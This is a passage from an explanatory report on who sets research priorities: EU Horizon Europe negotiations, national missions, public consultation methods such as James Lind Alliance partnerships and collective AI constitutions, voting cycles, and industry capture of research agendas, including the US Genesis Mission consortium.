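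The Commission opposes the councils. Marc Lemaître, who heads its research department, said in March that they would add "more complexity, heaviness and costly coordination" and weaken the Commission's financial accountability, according to Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course*. His objection resembles Truman's complaint about Bush's board. The Commission must answer for how the EU spends its budget, but would have less control over the people who helped decide where the money went.

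Ehler's criticism of the officials may be right, but it does not necessarily justify new councils. The research department lost some of its expertise after 2021, when the Commission moved daily grant management to outside agencies. The Commission could instead hire more specialists and let them change a failing call. Ehler's division of labour also depends on a clear line between priorities and calls, but the choice of test water in the arsenic programme shows that a technical detail can easily determine who benefits.

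In November 2026 the Parliament's research committee adopted a revised version that would create a single council of at least 30 independent experts. The council would advise on priorities and how to divide the money, and would help draft calls for proposals. The table compares the three positions.

| Decision | Commission's proposal | Council's position | Parliament's research committee |
|---|---|---|---|
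| Broad priorities | The Commission, in close connection with the Competitiveness Fund | The Commission, after formal advice from governments | Public authorities, advised by an expert council |
| Wording of calls | Commission officials | Commission officials, but governments could hold up many work programmes | The Commission, with experts helping to draft |
| Subjects of ERC projects | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, with strong guarantees for the ERC's budget |
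| Total budget | €175 billion | Not agreed | €200 billion |

These positions are easier to combine than they appear in the Brussels debate. Governments could vote on priorities and budgets, and experts could write the calls, which the Commission would have to approve and publish with reasons. This would use each group's strengths, but people affected by a mission would still have very little influence unless they were among the civil society members of the expert council.

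### Where the negotiations stand

The research committee backed its position on the main regulation by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). It also wants to raise the Competitiveness Fund from €234.3 billion to about €264 billion, according to the newspaper's *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). The full Parliament was expected to approve the committee's position on Horizon Europe at a later session.

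According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026), the Council's June agreement was partial because it left out the money, which depends on the EU's overall budget for 2028 to 2034. An early draft from Cyprus, then chairing the Council, would have reduced the Commission's figure for Horizon Europe to €167.9 billion.

Talks between the Parliament and the governments can start only when the Council has a full position, including the funding amounts. Officials hoped to settle the overall budget by the end of 2026, but European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) shows that it was still under negotiation in late November. At the start of December, 13 months before the programme was due to begin, it was still undecided who would choose its priorities.

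### Moonshots and RAISE

The Commission has already suggested some priorities. Its 2025 proposal lists 11 possible "moonshots", large projects that would combine money from Horizon Europe, the Competitiveness Fund, national governments and companies. They include a new particle collider at CERN, a quantum computer, clean aircraft, commercial fusion power, the "next generation" of AI and an end to water pollution.

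Some of these moonshots are much more precise than others. The fusion moonshot has a clear end point, a European plant supplying the grid by 2034. The AI moonshot is meant to go "well beyond the current AI wave" but includes no test of whether it has. The water moonshot aims to provide clean and affordable water for everyone at all times, and its description also mentions water treatment, reuse, desalination and the competitiveness of European industry. A call for arsenic filters and a call for recycling water in chemical plants would both fit.

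The Commission says moonshots should have a strong scientific component, create value across the EU and reduce the EU's dependence on others. It does not explain why these 11 met those criteria better than other projects. More than 2,000 people and organisations answered its public consultation on funding for competitiveness, but the Commission's summary reports their views on application procedures and fragmented funding, not on which moonshots they would choose.

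Ehler's draft would set stricter conditions for moonshots. Each would need a specific, measurable objective and a deadline. Before launching one, the Commission would have to commit all the relevant departments and win the support of member states. These conditions would probably rule out several entries on the current list as now worded. But the Parliament would not vote on the final choice, because the Commission would launch each moonshot by publishing a policy paper, much as it adopted the missions in 2021.

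The EU also has a virtual institute for AI in science, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which brings together computing power, data, researchers and funding. The Commission launched it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE resembles the platform behind the Genesis Mission but has no national list of challenges for scientists to work on.

That makes RAISE less likely to push every field towards one government's priorities. But Horizon Europe's work programmes still determine which fields get RAISE funding, so the dispute over calls is also about what Europe's publicly funded AI systems will work on.

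If RAISE funds research agents, someone will have to turn vague objectives such as "healthy soil" into something the agents can measure. The Council wants the Commission to give national representatives information about individual projects, including their scores, costs and results. It does not specifically ask for the objectives that project teams give their AI systems. Including them would let governments see how a team had interpreted the mission that governments agreed to.

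### National missions in the Netherlands, Japan and China

National governments have fewer parties to satisfy, but in the Netherlands, Japan and China this has only partly led to clearer missions.

The Dutch government adopted 25 missions in 2019. The ministries responsible for each subject framed them. Some of the targets were unusually exact, and they included a number for reducing inequality, which few governments put in a research policy. By 2040, for example, everyone in the country should live at least five more years in good health, and the gap in healthy years between the highest and lowest social groups should shrink by 30%.

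The ministries then left much of the detail to the "top sectors", partnerships of companies, researchers and officials that had guided Dutch innovation policy since 2011. These partnerships wrote the research agendas. They could pursue a target for healthy years by studying damp housing, low incomes or medical devices, and because they were built around industries, they had more to contribute on devices. When many things affect an outcome, a precise target can leave as much room for interpretation as a vague one.

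When the Dutch government renewed the agendas for 2024 to 2027, after the pandemic, it added a mission to protect people from health threats that disrupt society. In 2024 it also published a national strategy that prioritized ten technologies. Unlike the missions, which had started from social problems, this strategy was based on what Dutch companies and laboratories might do well. A separate Dutch research agenda had begun with questions from the public.

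Japan's Moonshot programme started from visions of the distant future. In 2019 a small advisory council proposed 25 example goals, and the government also invited ideas from the public. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, adopted six goals in January 2020. One of them is for people to be free from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050.

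Almost nobody could object to a goal like that, and almost any research on robots or brain implants could count towards it. The programme director for each goal and the project managers under them make the real choices, with much of the freedom of their counterparts at DARPA. Another, more definite goal calls for AI robots that can discover important scientific principles on their own by 2050, with systems that can do so for specific problems by 2030.

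Japan has since added four goals. It added one on health within months, two in 2021 on controlling extreme weather and on mental well-being, and one on fusion energy in 2023. Before adding the 2021 goals, the government paid teams of mostly young researchers to study what society might need. This brought in people who will still be working when the deadlines arrive, but researchers are not a cross-section of the public.

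China's leaders can set a direction without negotiating with an independent parliament or rival parties. In 2023 the country's science ministry and its main funder of basic research launched a programme on AI for science that named a few fields, including drug development, genetics, crop breeding and new materials. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a much broader plan, "AI Plus", which puts science first among six areas for using AI.

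The plan's best-known targets are for adoption. It calls for use of new AI devices and agents across the six areas to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A laboratory could help meet these targets by using an agent for routine work, even if the agent didn't help it discover anything. Ministries and provincial governments have to turn the plan into projects, so local officials still have considerable influence over which scientific problems receive attention.

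The need for agreement therefore explains only part of why missions are vague. It fits the EU well, where 27 governments had to accept the same five areas, but it does not explain Japan's visions or China's plan, which fewer people had to agree on. A simpler reason is that a central government rarely knows enough to choose good research problems in advance, as Polanyi argued, so it has to leave room for people who know more.

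That reason justifies delegating the technical choices, but it does not settle who should make the other choices. Dutch industrial partnerships, Japanese programme directors and Chinese provincial officials all interpret a national goal, and each group answers to different people. Japan's list grew from six goals to ten, much as Genesis grew from 26 challenges to 33. Adding a goal lets a government take up a new cause without telling supporters of an older one that their problem matters less, although they will eventually see this in the budget.

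## Citizens and affected groups: methods for asking them

The officials who interpret a national mission usually answer to a ministry, an industry or another government, and few answer directly to the people whose water or health the mission concerns. The EU's mission boards consulted citizens, but only after politicians had chosen the five mission areas. Other organisers have consulted people earlier. Their methods differ in whom they invite, what those people decide and what happens to the result.

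### Patients, carers and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2003, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions researchers should answer first. It does this through "priority setting partnerships", most of which cover a single condition. Each partnership finds its own funding and cannot take money from companies, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024). *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026) reports that the Alliance has supported more than 200 partnerships.

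Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, describe how a partnership arrives at its list:

1. It runs an open survey that asks patients, carers and clinicians which questions they would like research to answer.
2. An information specialist merges similar questions, and the partnership removes any that a recent, reliable review of the evidence has already answered.
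3. Patients, carers and clinicians vote on the remaining questions, usually online, to produce a shortlist of up to 30.
4. At a workshop, small groups with neutral facilitators rank the shortlist. The organisers add up the ranks, change the membership of the groups and repeat the exercise, for up to three rounds. The whole meeting then agrees on a top ten.

The partnership publishes the list and tries to persuade funders and researchers to take it up, but they do not have to.

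The Alliance grew partly out of a study of knee osteoarthritis research. In 2000, Tallon and colleagues found that the vast majority of published treatment studies tested drugs. Patients and clinicians had little interest in more drug trials and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the condition.

Crowe and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across more conditions. They classified the treatments mentioned in all 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions such as asthma, schizophrenia and pressure ulcers. They did the same for random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited patients in the UK and appeared in an international register between 2003 and 2012.

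| Source of the treatments | Treatments mentioned | Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' priorities | 126 | 23 (18%) |
| Non-commercial trials | 1,069 | 397 (37%) |
| Commercial trials | 798 | 689 (86%) |

The commercial figure is unsurprising, since drug companies run trials to get drugs approved. The non-commercial figure matters more for public agencies, because drugs made up twice as large a share of treatments in non-commercial trials as in the partnerships' priorities.

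The comparison has weaknesses. The trials could concern any disease, while the priorities came from 14 conditions, so part of the gap may reflect different illnesses. That probably does not explain all of it, because Tallon's study compared priorities and research for a single condition and found a gap in the same direction. Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that the register may miss other kinds of research on non-drug treatments. One of them, Iain Chalmers, also helped found the Alliance.

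Both studies suggest that asking patients and clinicians produces a different agenda from the one researchers would set, partly because some questions never occur to researchers. Neither study proves that patients and clinicians choose better. Stephen Holgate, a leading respiratory researcher, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have discovered how much support there was for studying breathing exercises. A funder later paid for a trial of the exercises.

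### What funders did with the lists

Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, a summary of a dissertation, covers 525 of the Alliance's priorities. Of these, 17% led to funded research and 45% led to follow-up work of any kind, including funded research. Nobody knows how many of the funded projects would have been funded without the lists.

The lists' influence may be smaller than these figures suggest. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people who between them knew about 25 partnerships. They heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority, or who had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers tended to cite the lists in support of studies they already wanted to do. Some interviewees worried that applicants would stretch a broadly worded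 priority to cover a favourite idea.

Tatum found that funders were more likely to support questions that specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, as a clinical trial does. Clear questions may simply be easier to fund, but this pattern could also recreate the bias that the partnerships set out to correct, because changes to services or family life are harder to put in that form.

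A priority can also change meaning when someone turns it into a project. After a partnership on childhood disability asked about managing continence problems, the UK's National Institute for Health Research invited bids to survey what the health service was doing. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families did for themselves. The researchers they worked with included this point in their successful bid, and two parents joined the study as co-investigators. Staley and colleagues found that few partnerships had involved patients or carers at this stage, which in the water agency's programme is when somebody chooses the test water.

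Lists of priorities seem to have more effect when the people who write them can act on them. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors and researchers in the UK and Ireland drew up its own priorities without consulting patients or families. The network reports that its members have since addressed most of them. The partnership on Lyme disease, whose long-term form is medically disputed, could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no British study had addressed its priorities.

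### The Dutch National Research Agenda

The Dutch government asked a coalition of universities, research bodies and employers' groups to write a national research agenda. In April 2015 the coalition invited all residents to submit questions for scientists through a website, and a popular television talk show encouraged viewers to do so. The coalition received 11,700 questions, 4,620 of them from organisations.

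The steering committee's own account, *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, describes how the questions were narrowed down. Five juries of scientists had planned to assess every question but received far too many. Software sorted the questions into groups, which the juries reorganised into 248 clusters, each with one overarching question. That question had to be groundbreaking, researchable within ten years, and suited either to an existing strong Dutch research group or to one that there was a good case for creating. About 900 people discussed the clusters at three conferences, and editors then reduced them to 140.

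The public therefore submitted the questions but did not rank them. Someone who asked about lead pipes might find the question grouped into a broad cluster on healthy living, with no way of knowing whether it still had any influence.

Ministers had wanted a few themes. The steering committee admits that the participants kept putting off choosing them, first in the juries and then at the conferences. Each organisation wanted to recognise itself in the result, and with no new money on offer, nobody had a reason to give way. The committee settled for 16 "routes" that linked related questions. Asking the public had not removed the difficulty governments face when they negotiate a mission.

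Funding for the agenda came later. The Dutch research council took over the agenda in 2018, and Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* puts the agenda's budget at €130 million a year. By then the agenda had 25 routes, each with its own network of researchers and other organisations.

The steering committee had expected a fundamental review after about seven years. Instead, the education ministry asked for a "light" update, according to the Nationale Wetenschapsagenda's *Portfolio voor onderzoek 2023 en verder*. The research council held no new public consultation, left the 140 questions unchanged and let the networks revise their own texts. Researchers can still point to the agenda's public origin, but the people who sent in questions in 2015 have had little control over what it became.

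### Citizens' assemblies

The organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations. An assembly is meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to study the subject, whereas the James Lind partnerships look for people with a stake in it.

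A Danish forerunner of these assemblies changed which research the state funded. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, brought together a small panel of lay volunteers to question experts on gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament then excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.

Most assemblies have less effect because they only advise. In early 2024 Belgium's government asked 60 people chosen by lot what they wanted from European policy on AI, but it had no duty to follow their report. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate unfiltered, but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

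Assemblies are probably better suited to setting limits and conditions than to choosing from long lists of possible projects. A panel can decide in a few weekends whether the state should pay for a controversial kind of research, but it would need much longer to compare 26 challenges as different as fusion and building permits.

### Public input to the rules of AI models

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let members of the public write one.

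*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used an online platform to propose principles and vote on each other's. The participants cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. Software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with support from 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

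About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model obeyed its constitution.

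*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a statement failed if more than about 28% of either group withheld agreement. But a small minority spread across both groups could not block a statement.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to prompts it had chosen. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

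Both projects concern how an AI system behaves once it has a task. People who agree that the system should be honest can still disagree about whether it should work on arsenic or lead. Anthropic's method would also be awkward for choosing research problems, because it keeps only the statements that almost everyone accepts. It would easily keep "everyone should have safe water" but probably drop "deal with arsenic before lead," leaving the agency with the mandate it started from.

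### When a majority has no first choice

Suppose the water agency asks everyone concerned and gets honest answers. Three groups of equal size rank three possible challenges, and each puts its own problem first. Families with arsenic in their wells put dry wells second because they depend on wells too. Families whose wells run dry expect to join the public supply, so they put its lead pipes second. Households with lead pipes put arsenic second because it is also a poison.

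| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with arsenic | Arsenic | Dry wells | Lead pipes |
| Families with dry wells | Dry wells | Lead pipes | Arsenic |
| Households with lead pipes | Lead pipes | Arsenic | Dry wells |

Two of the three groups prefer arsenic to dry wells, and two prefer dry wells to lead pipes. Two also prefer lead pipes to arsenic, although the first two results might suggest the opposite. Whichever challenge the agency picks, two-thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative.

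If the agency holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining challenge, the order decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic or dry wells | Arsenic | Arsenic or lead pipes | Lead pipes |
| Dry wells or lead pipes | Dry wells | Dry wells or arsenic | Arsenic |
| Lead pipes or arsenic | Lead pipes | Lead pipes or dry wells | Dry wells |

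The challenge left out of the first vote always wins, so an official who wants to fund arsenic filters only has to schedule arsenic last and can then truthfully say that a majority chose it.

Adding up ranks, as the James Lind workshops do, avoids the cycle but can let an official change the winner by adding a proposal. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, all three challenges tie on three points. Suppose an official adds a fourth challenge, arsenic testing kits, and every group ranks it just below arsenic filters. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, arsenic filters get six points, lead pipes five, dry wells four and testing kits three. Filters now win, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Merging similar proposals, as both the James Lind partnerships and Huang and colleagues did, makes this manipulation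 harder, but somebody still has to judge which proposals are similar.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule always follows a unanimous preference, and the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two, then one person's preferences are decisive.

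Majority voting produces a stable winner instead of a cycle if everyone judges the options along a single scale, such as how much to spend. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion tended to bring people's rankings closer to this pattern. Cycles are harder to avoid when the vote is about dividing money between groups. If three groups start with equal shares of the budget, any two can vote to split the third group's share, and the loser can then offer one of them a better deal.

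This also limits what AI could contribute by predicting people's preferences. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) compares such a system to one that can forecast an election perfectly. Announcing the forecast would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. In the water example, even if an AI system predicted every family's ranking exactly, there might also be no majority choice, and someone would then have to choose the rule for combining the rankings.

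### Small samples, organisers and future people

Critics often say that a few dozen people cannot speak for a country, and they are right when organisers report a vote as a measure of public opinion. With 1,000 people chosen at random, measured support is usually within about 3 percentage points of the true figure, but with 60 people the margin is about 13 points. Larger numbers do not help if people choose for themselves whether to take part, as they did in the Netherlands. Small groups are more useful for finding questions and reasons, because it takes only one asthma patient to raise the subject of breathing exercises.

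The objection about the organisers' influence is harder to answer. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 example statements, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI and removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give a model that ability. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They had a reason for each choice, and they published the choices and the anonymous data so that others could check them. Publication lets outsiders criticise the organisers, but participants can correct the organisers only if they have the power to add options and reject the final wording.

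None of these methods can consult people not yet born, who may benefit most from basic research. One organiser told Staley and colleagues that patients would never raise some basic science questions that could be key to medical progress. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as though they were living in 2060. These residents tended to favour more demanding long-term projects than those who spoke for themselves. The exercise can counter short-sightedness, but as in Kitcher's ideal deliberation, the imagined people cannot object to what others decide for them.

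Consultation also costs money and takes time. The Dutch organisers had nine months and still ran out of time to choose. Heidari and Mohseni reply that communities can save full deliberation for important decisions, such as research priorities, and delegate routine ones. An agency with a ten-year mission could start on the least disputed work while it consults people about the rest.

### Participation in setting AI scientists' goals

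King argues that affected communities should help decide the objectives of AI scientists, particularly where experiments could put them at risk or use their data, environment or biological resources. He suggests public consultation, community representatives, agreements to share benefits and a chance to appeal against research decisions. Appeals would add the most to the methods above, which generally give people no way to challenge what a funder does with their answers.

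King also imagines "virtual research councils", AI systems that would divide computing power, laboratory time and samples among research programmes, within objectives people have authorised. The councils would reserve some resources for neglected problems. Whether a problem counts as neglected depends partly on whose needs matter, so affected groups would have good reason to want a say in the councils' instructions as well as their broad objectives.

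Some AI agents already choose their own research questions. In the experiments in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people chose only the general area, pairing a technology with a societal problem. The agents produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields and carried out five studies without advice on the research. Their procedure was designed to avoid questions that they could not check against public data. This is a sensible guard against unfounded results, but it steers agents away from problems that nobody has measured, such as contamination in private wells that no authority tests.

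Agents could also improve consultation. The Dutch juries relied on broad clusters because they could not assess 11,700 questions one by one. Agents could check each question against the published evidence and tell the person who asked it what researchers already know. They could also record how each question became part of a larger one, so the family asking about lead pipes could see where its question went and complain if it had disappeared.

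## How an objective comes to serve an organised interest

A family that answers a water agency's survey may get one chance to influence the programme, while a company that makes filter materials can meet officials all year, comment on drafts and lend the agency its engineers. The company has good reason to make the effort, because a decision to fund filter research could earn it millions and would cost each taxpayer very little. If the agency chooses filters, the company may simply have given it good evidence. The choice would be capture if the company had instead steered the agency away from something that would have helped more people, such as extending the public supply.

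### A test for capture

The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. They often succeed because, as *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains, a company has far more at stake in a decision than any one member of the public, and a scattered public struggles to organise against it.

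Stigler also thought that researchers could work out a policy's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll objected that almost every policy makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They think that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

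1. Give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone else to show it is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special interest.
3. Show that the special interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Neither a motive nor a prediction meets this standard. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because it would come to adopt the railways' point of view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what Olney expected.

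They wrote the test for regulators but note that groups other than the regulated industry, such as trade unions, can also capture a policy. The same three questions apply to a research agency's choice of objectives. Capture is weak if the public still gains from a programme, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with the programme scrapped or replaced.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard for identifying capture will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to prove. That is reasonable when making an accusation, but an agency that wants to prevent capture should act on weaker evidence, since the money will have been spent by the time anyone has proof.

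### How organised interests steer research

A US dental programme comes close to meeting the full test. In 1971 the National Institute of Dental Research began a mission to eliminate most tooth decay within a decade. Cristin Kearns, Stanton Glantz and Laura Schmidt studied internal sugar industry documents and reported in 2015 that the industry knew sugar damaged teeth. It therefore promoted research into ways of protecting teeth without eating less sugar, such as a vaccine against decay and enzymes to break up plaque. Its trade body built close ties with the institute's leaders, and some scientists advised both organisations. The institute's first call for research proposals incorporated 78% of a report that the trade body had submitted, and left out work that could have harmed the industry.

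The documents show intent and action, and few people would dispute that reducing tooth decay is in the public interest. The second part of the test is less certain, because the institute's leaders had already decided that persuading people to eat less sugar was possible in theory but impractical, so they might have neglected diet anyway.

The sugar industry drafted the plan, had links to the experts who reviewed it, and framed tooth decay as a problem that a new product could solve. A company can frame a problem this way without deceiving anyone. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry sponsorship in 2018 and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. A filter company's engineers may sincerely see unsafe water as a filter problem because they know filters. Officials who spend years with them may come to see it that way too. The legal scholar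 James Kwak calls this "cultural capture", though Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the company set out to change how officials think.

A company can also gain influence by supplying the only tool that works. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI models to US federal agencies for $1, and Amazon's cloud business offered the government $1 billion in credits, according to Quartz. Anthropic's offer ran until 10 August 2026, according to the reseller Carahsoft. Agencies have good reason to take such offers seriously. Suppose, though, that the water agency builds its data systems and laboratory robots around one company's research agent, and then the price rises or the agent plans field trials poorly. Officials may find it easier to drop the field trials than to replace the agent.

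Public laboratories are also organised interests. A laboratory that renames its current work to fit a new mission protects its staff and budget, whether or not the work is the best use of the money. The 60-day deadline explains the laboratories' influence on the Genesis list at least as well as lobbying does. Calling this influence capture would require evidence that the laboratories had pushed better challenges off the list.

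### Capture by the government of the day

An elected government that changes research priorities is usually doing its job. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser and budget director told agencies to build the administration's priorities into their 2028 budget requests, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Scientists may think the priorities are bad, but the instruction was public, and voters and Congress can respond to it.

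The governing party also has interests of its own, such as rewarding the places that support it. In January 2026 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled against the Department of Energy for ending a group of energy grants mainly because the recipients were in states that had voted against Trump. The government's lawyers had conceded the reason, and it is hard to describe a public interest that depends on how a grantee's neighbours voted. The grants were not part of Genesis, but the case comes closer to meeting the test than anything critics have shown about the mission's company partners.

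This kind of capture is hard to guard against because the usual remedy for industry influence is stronger political control, and the presidential control that Truman favoured would also give a president the means to punish opponents.

### The Genesis consortium

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations that wanted to work on the Genesis Mission, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), they either had answered a request for information or already had related projects with the department.

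The department launched a formal Genesis Mission Consortium the following February. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July the consortium had 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, alongside the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, and that its members had committed more than $800 million. By November about 70 organisations were participating, and industry had committed $2.5 billion to the mission.

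*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in October. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged most of it, at $1 billion and $500 million respectively, and OpenAI pledged $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (IANS, 2026).

These pledges are strong evidence that the department depends on the companies. Gil told FedScoop that a shortage of funding was "why partnerships are important". The companies are mainly offering computing, access to models and tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to meter their services. The department cannot spend tokens on a field trial or a technician's salary, so a team with plenty of free computing and little cash has a reason to prefer questions it can answer on a computer. The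 companies also set the price of what they give, so $2.5 billion in credits is probably worth less to the department than $2.5 billion from Congress.

The department's March call for proposals also required every large team to include a company and a national laboratory, while universities were optional. The first 278 projects involved 157 companies and 142 universities, according to AIP. But companies led few of the projects, and the department expected to spend no more than about a fifth of a project's budget on the companies involved. Companies also had to pay at least 20% of their own research costs.

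None of this meets the test for capture. The department published its challenges in February, three days after it launched the consortium and months before the large pledges, so companies could not have used those pledges to buy places on the original list. Several future members had an opportunity to influence the list when they met the Energy Secretary, Gil and Kratsios at the White House in December, while officials were still choosing the challenges. But nobody has produced a company draft that became a challenge, as happened with the sugar report, or shown that the department dropped a better idea because a company objected.

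The annual updates to the list are a greater risk, because officials will now know which companies are paying for what. The consortium's technical work is another risk. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes "member-driven" working groups on subjects including testing AI models and setting data standards. A company that sells models could therefore help decide how the mission evaluates them.

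The government's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that AI companies control the mission. In early 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy began to review all its contracts with Anthropic. By June the department no longer listed the company among its partners, although Anthropic was pledging money again by October.

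The episode also shows how a research programme can lose a tool for reasons unrelated to research. Idaho National Laboratory had been trying out Anthropic's Claude for coding and other tasks. In a separate dispute in June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users for more than two weeks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

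### The data centre challenge

One of the original 26 challenges is "Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers", and several of the mission's partners run data centres or sell chips for them. The Department of Energy wants AI to speed up the building of data centres and their connection to the electricity grid. The entries on nuclear power, the grid and microelectronics also mention data centres as a reason for the work.

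The department does cite a public interest that others can check. It promises "secure, reliable, and affordable energy for consumers", and the administration said at the mission's launch that Genesis would address rising power prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*. Some of the research could even burden the companies, since it covers "load flexibility", which can mean that a data centre uses less power when the grid is under strain.

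It is much harder to show that policy shifted away from this interest. The department already supported a centre of expertise on data centre energy at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so its officials could have proposed the challenge without prompting. The president had also made American leadership in AI a priority before the mission existed. The companies had a motive to ask for the challenge and could have done so at the December meeting. Their replies to the department's requests for information might show whether they asked for it and what they wanted it to cover.

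The framing is still open to criticism because the entry treats rapid growth in data centres as a given and the supply of power as the problem to solve. Someone who started from household bills might first study who should pay for new power lines. The grid challenge at least has a target of improving the cost and reliability of electricity by 10%. The data centre challenge has no numerical target for consumers, so the department could declare success when data centres open sooner, even if families pay more.

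### Industry partnerships in Horizon Europe

Companies have more formal power in some of the EU's research partnerships. In a "joint undertaking", the EU and an industry association share the costs and sit on a governing board that approves the research programme. In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, which ran under earlier EU research programmes, the Commission and the European drug industry's association each held half the votes. The partnership continued under a new name in Horizon Europe.

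In 2020 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the companies had rejected a 2017 Commission proposal for research on preparing vaccines before an epidemic began. Their refusal stopped the project, and after Covid-19 the public interest in such research was obvious. The initiative replied that the proposal had been small in scope and that it was already funding other work on infectious diseases, both of which weaken the claim that the refusal did much damage. The companies' intent is also unclear, since they might have doubted the science or seen no profit in it.

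In this case, the EU had given the companies a decision right, so they did not need to capture anyone. The arrangement gets companies to pay for research they consider useful, but it also lets them block research that only the public wants. The EU could avoid this by keeping a separate budget for topics the companies reject.

The companies mostly contribute staff time, equipment and their own research, and industry has rejected a move to cash contributions, according to a Science|Business headline in AIP's July newsletter. A company that contributes its own research can choose work it would have done anyway, whereas the partnership could spend cash on a rival's better idea.

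### Why agencies still want partners

*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) argues that critics who treat any close relationship between officials and industry as corrupt overlook what the public gains from it. Companies have information that nobody else has, and they share it more readily with officials they trust. Reiss would look to evidence to determine when these relationships serve the public.

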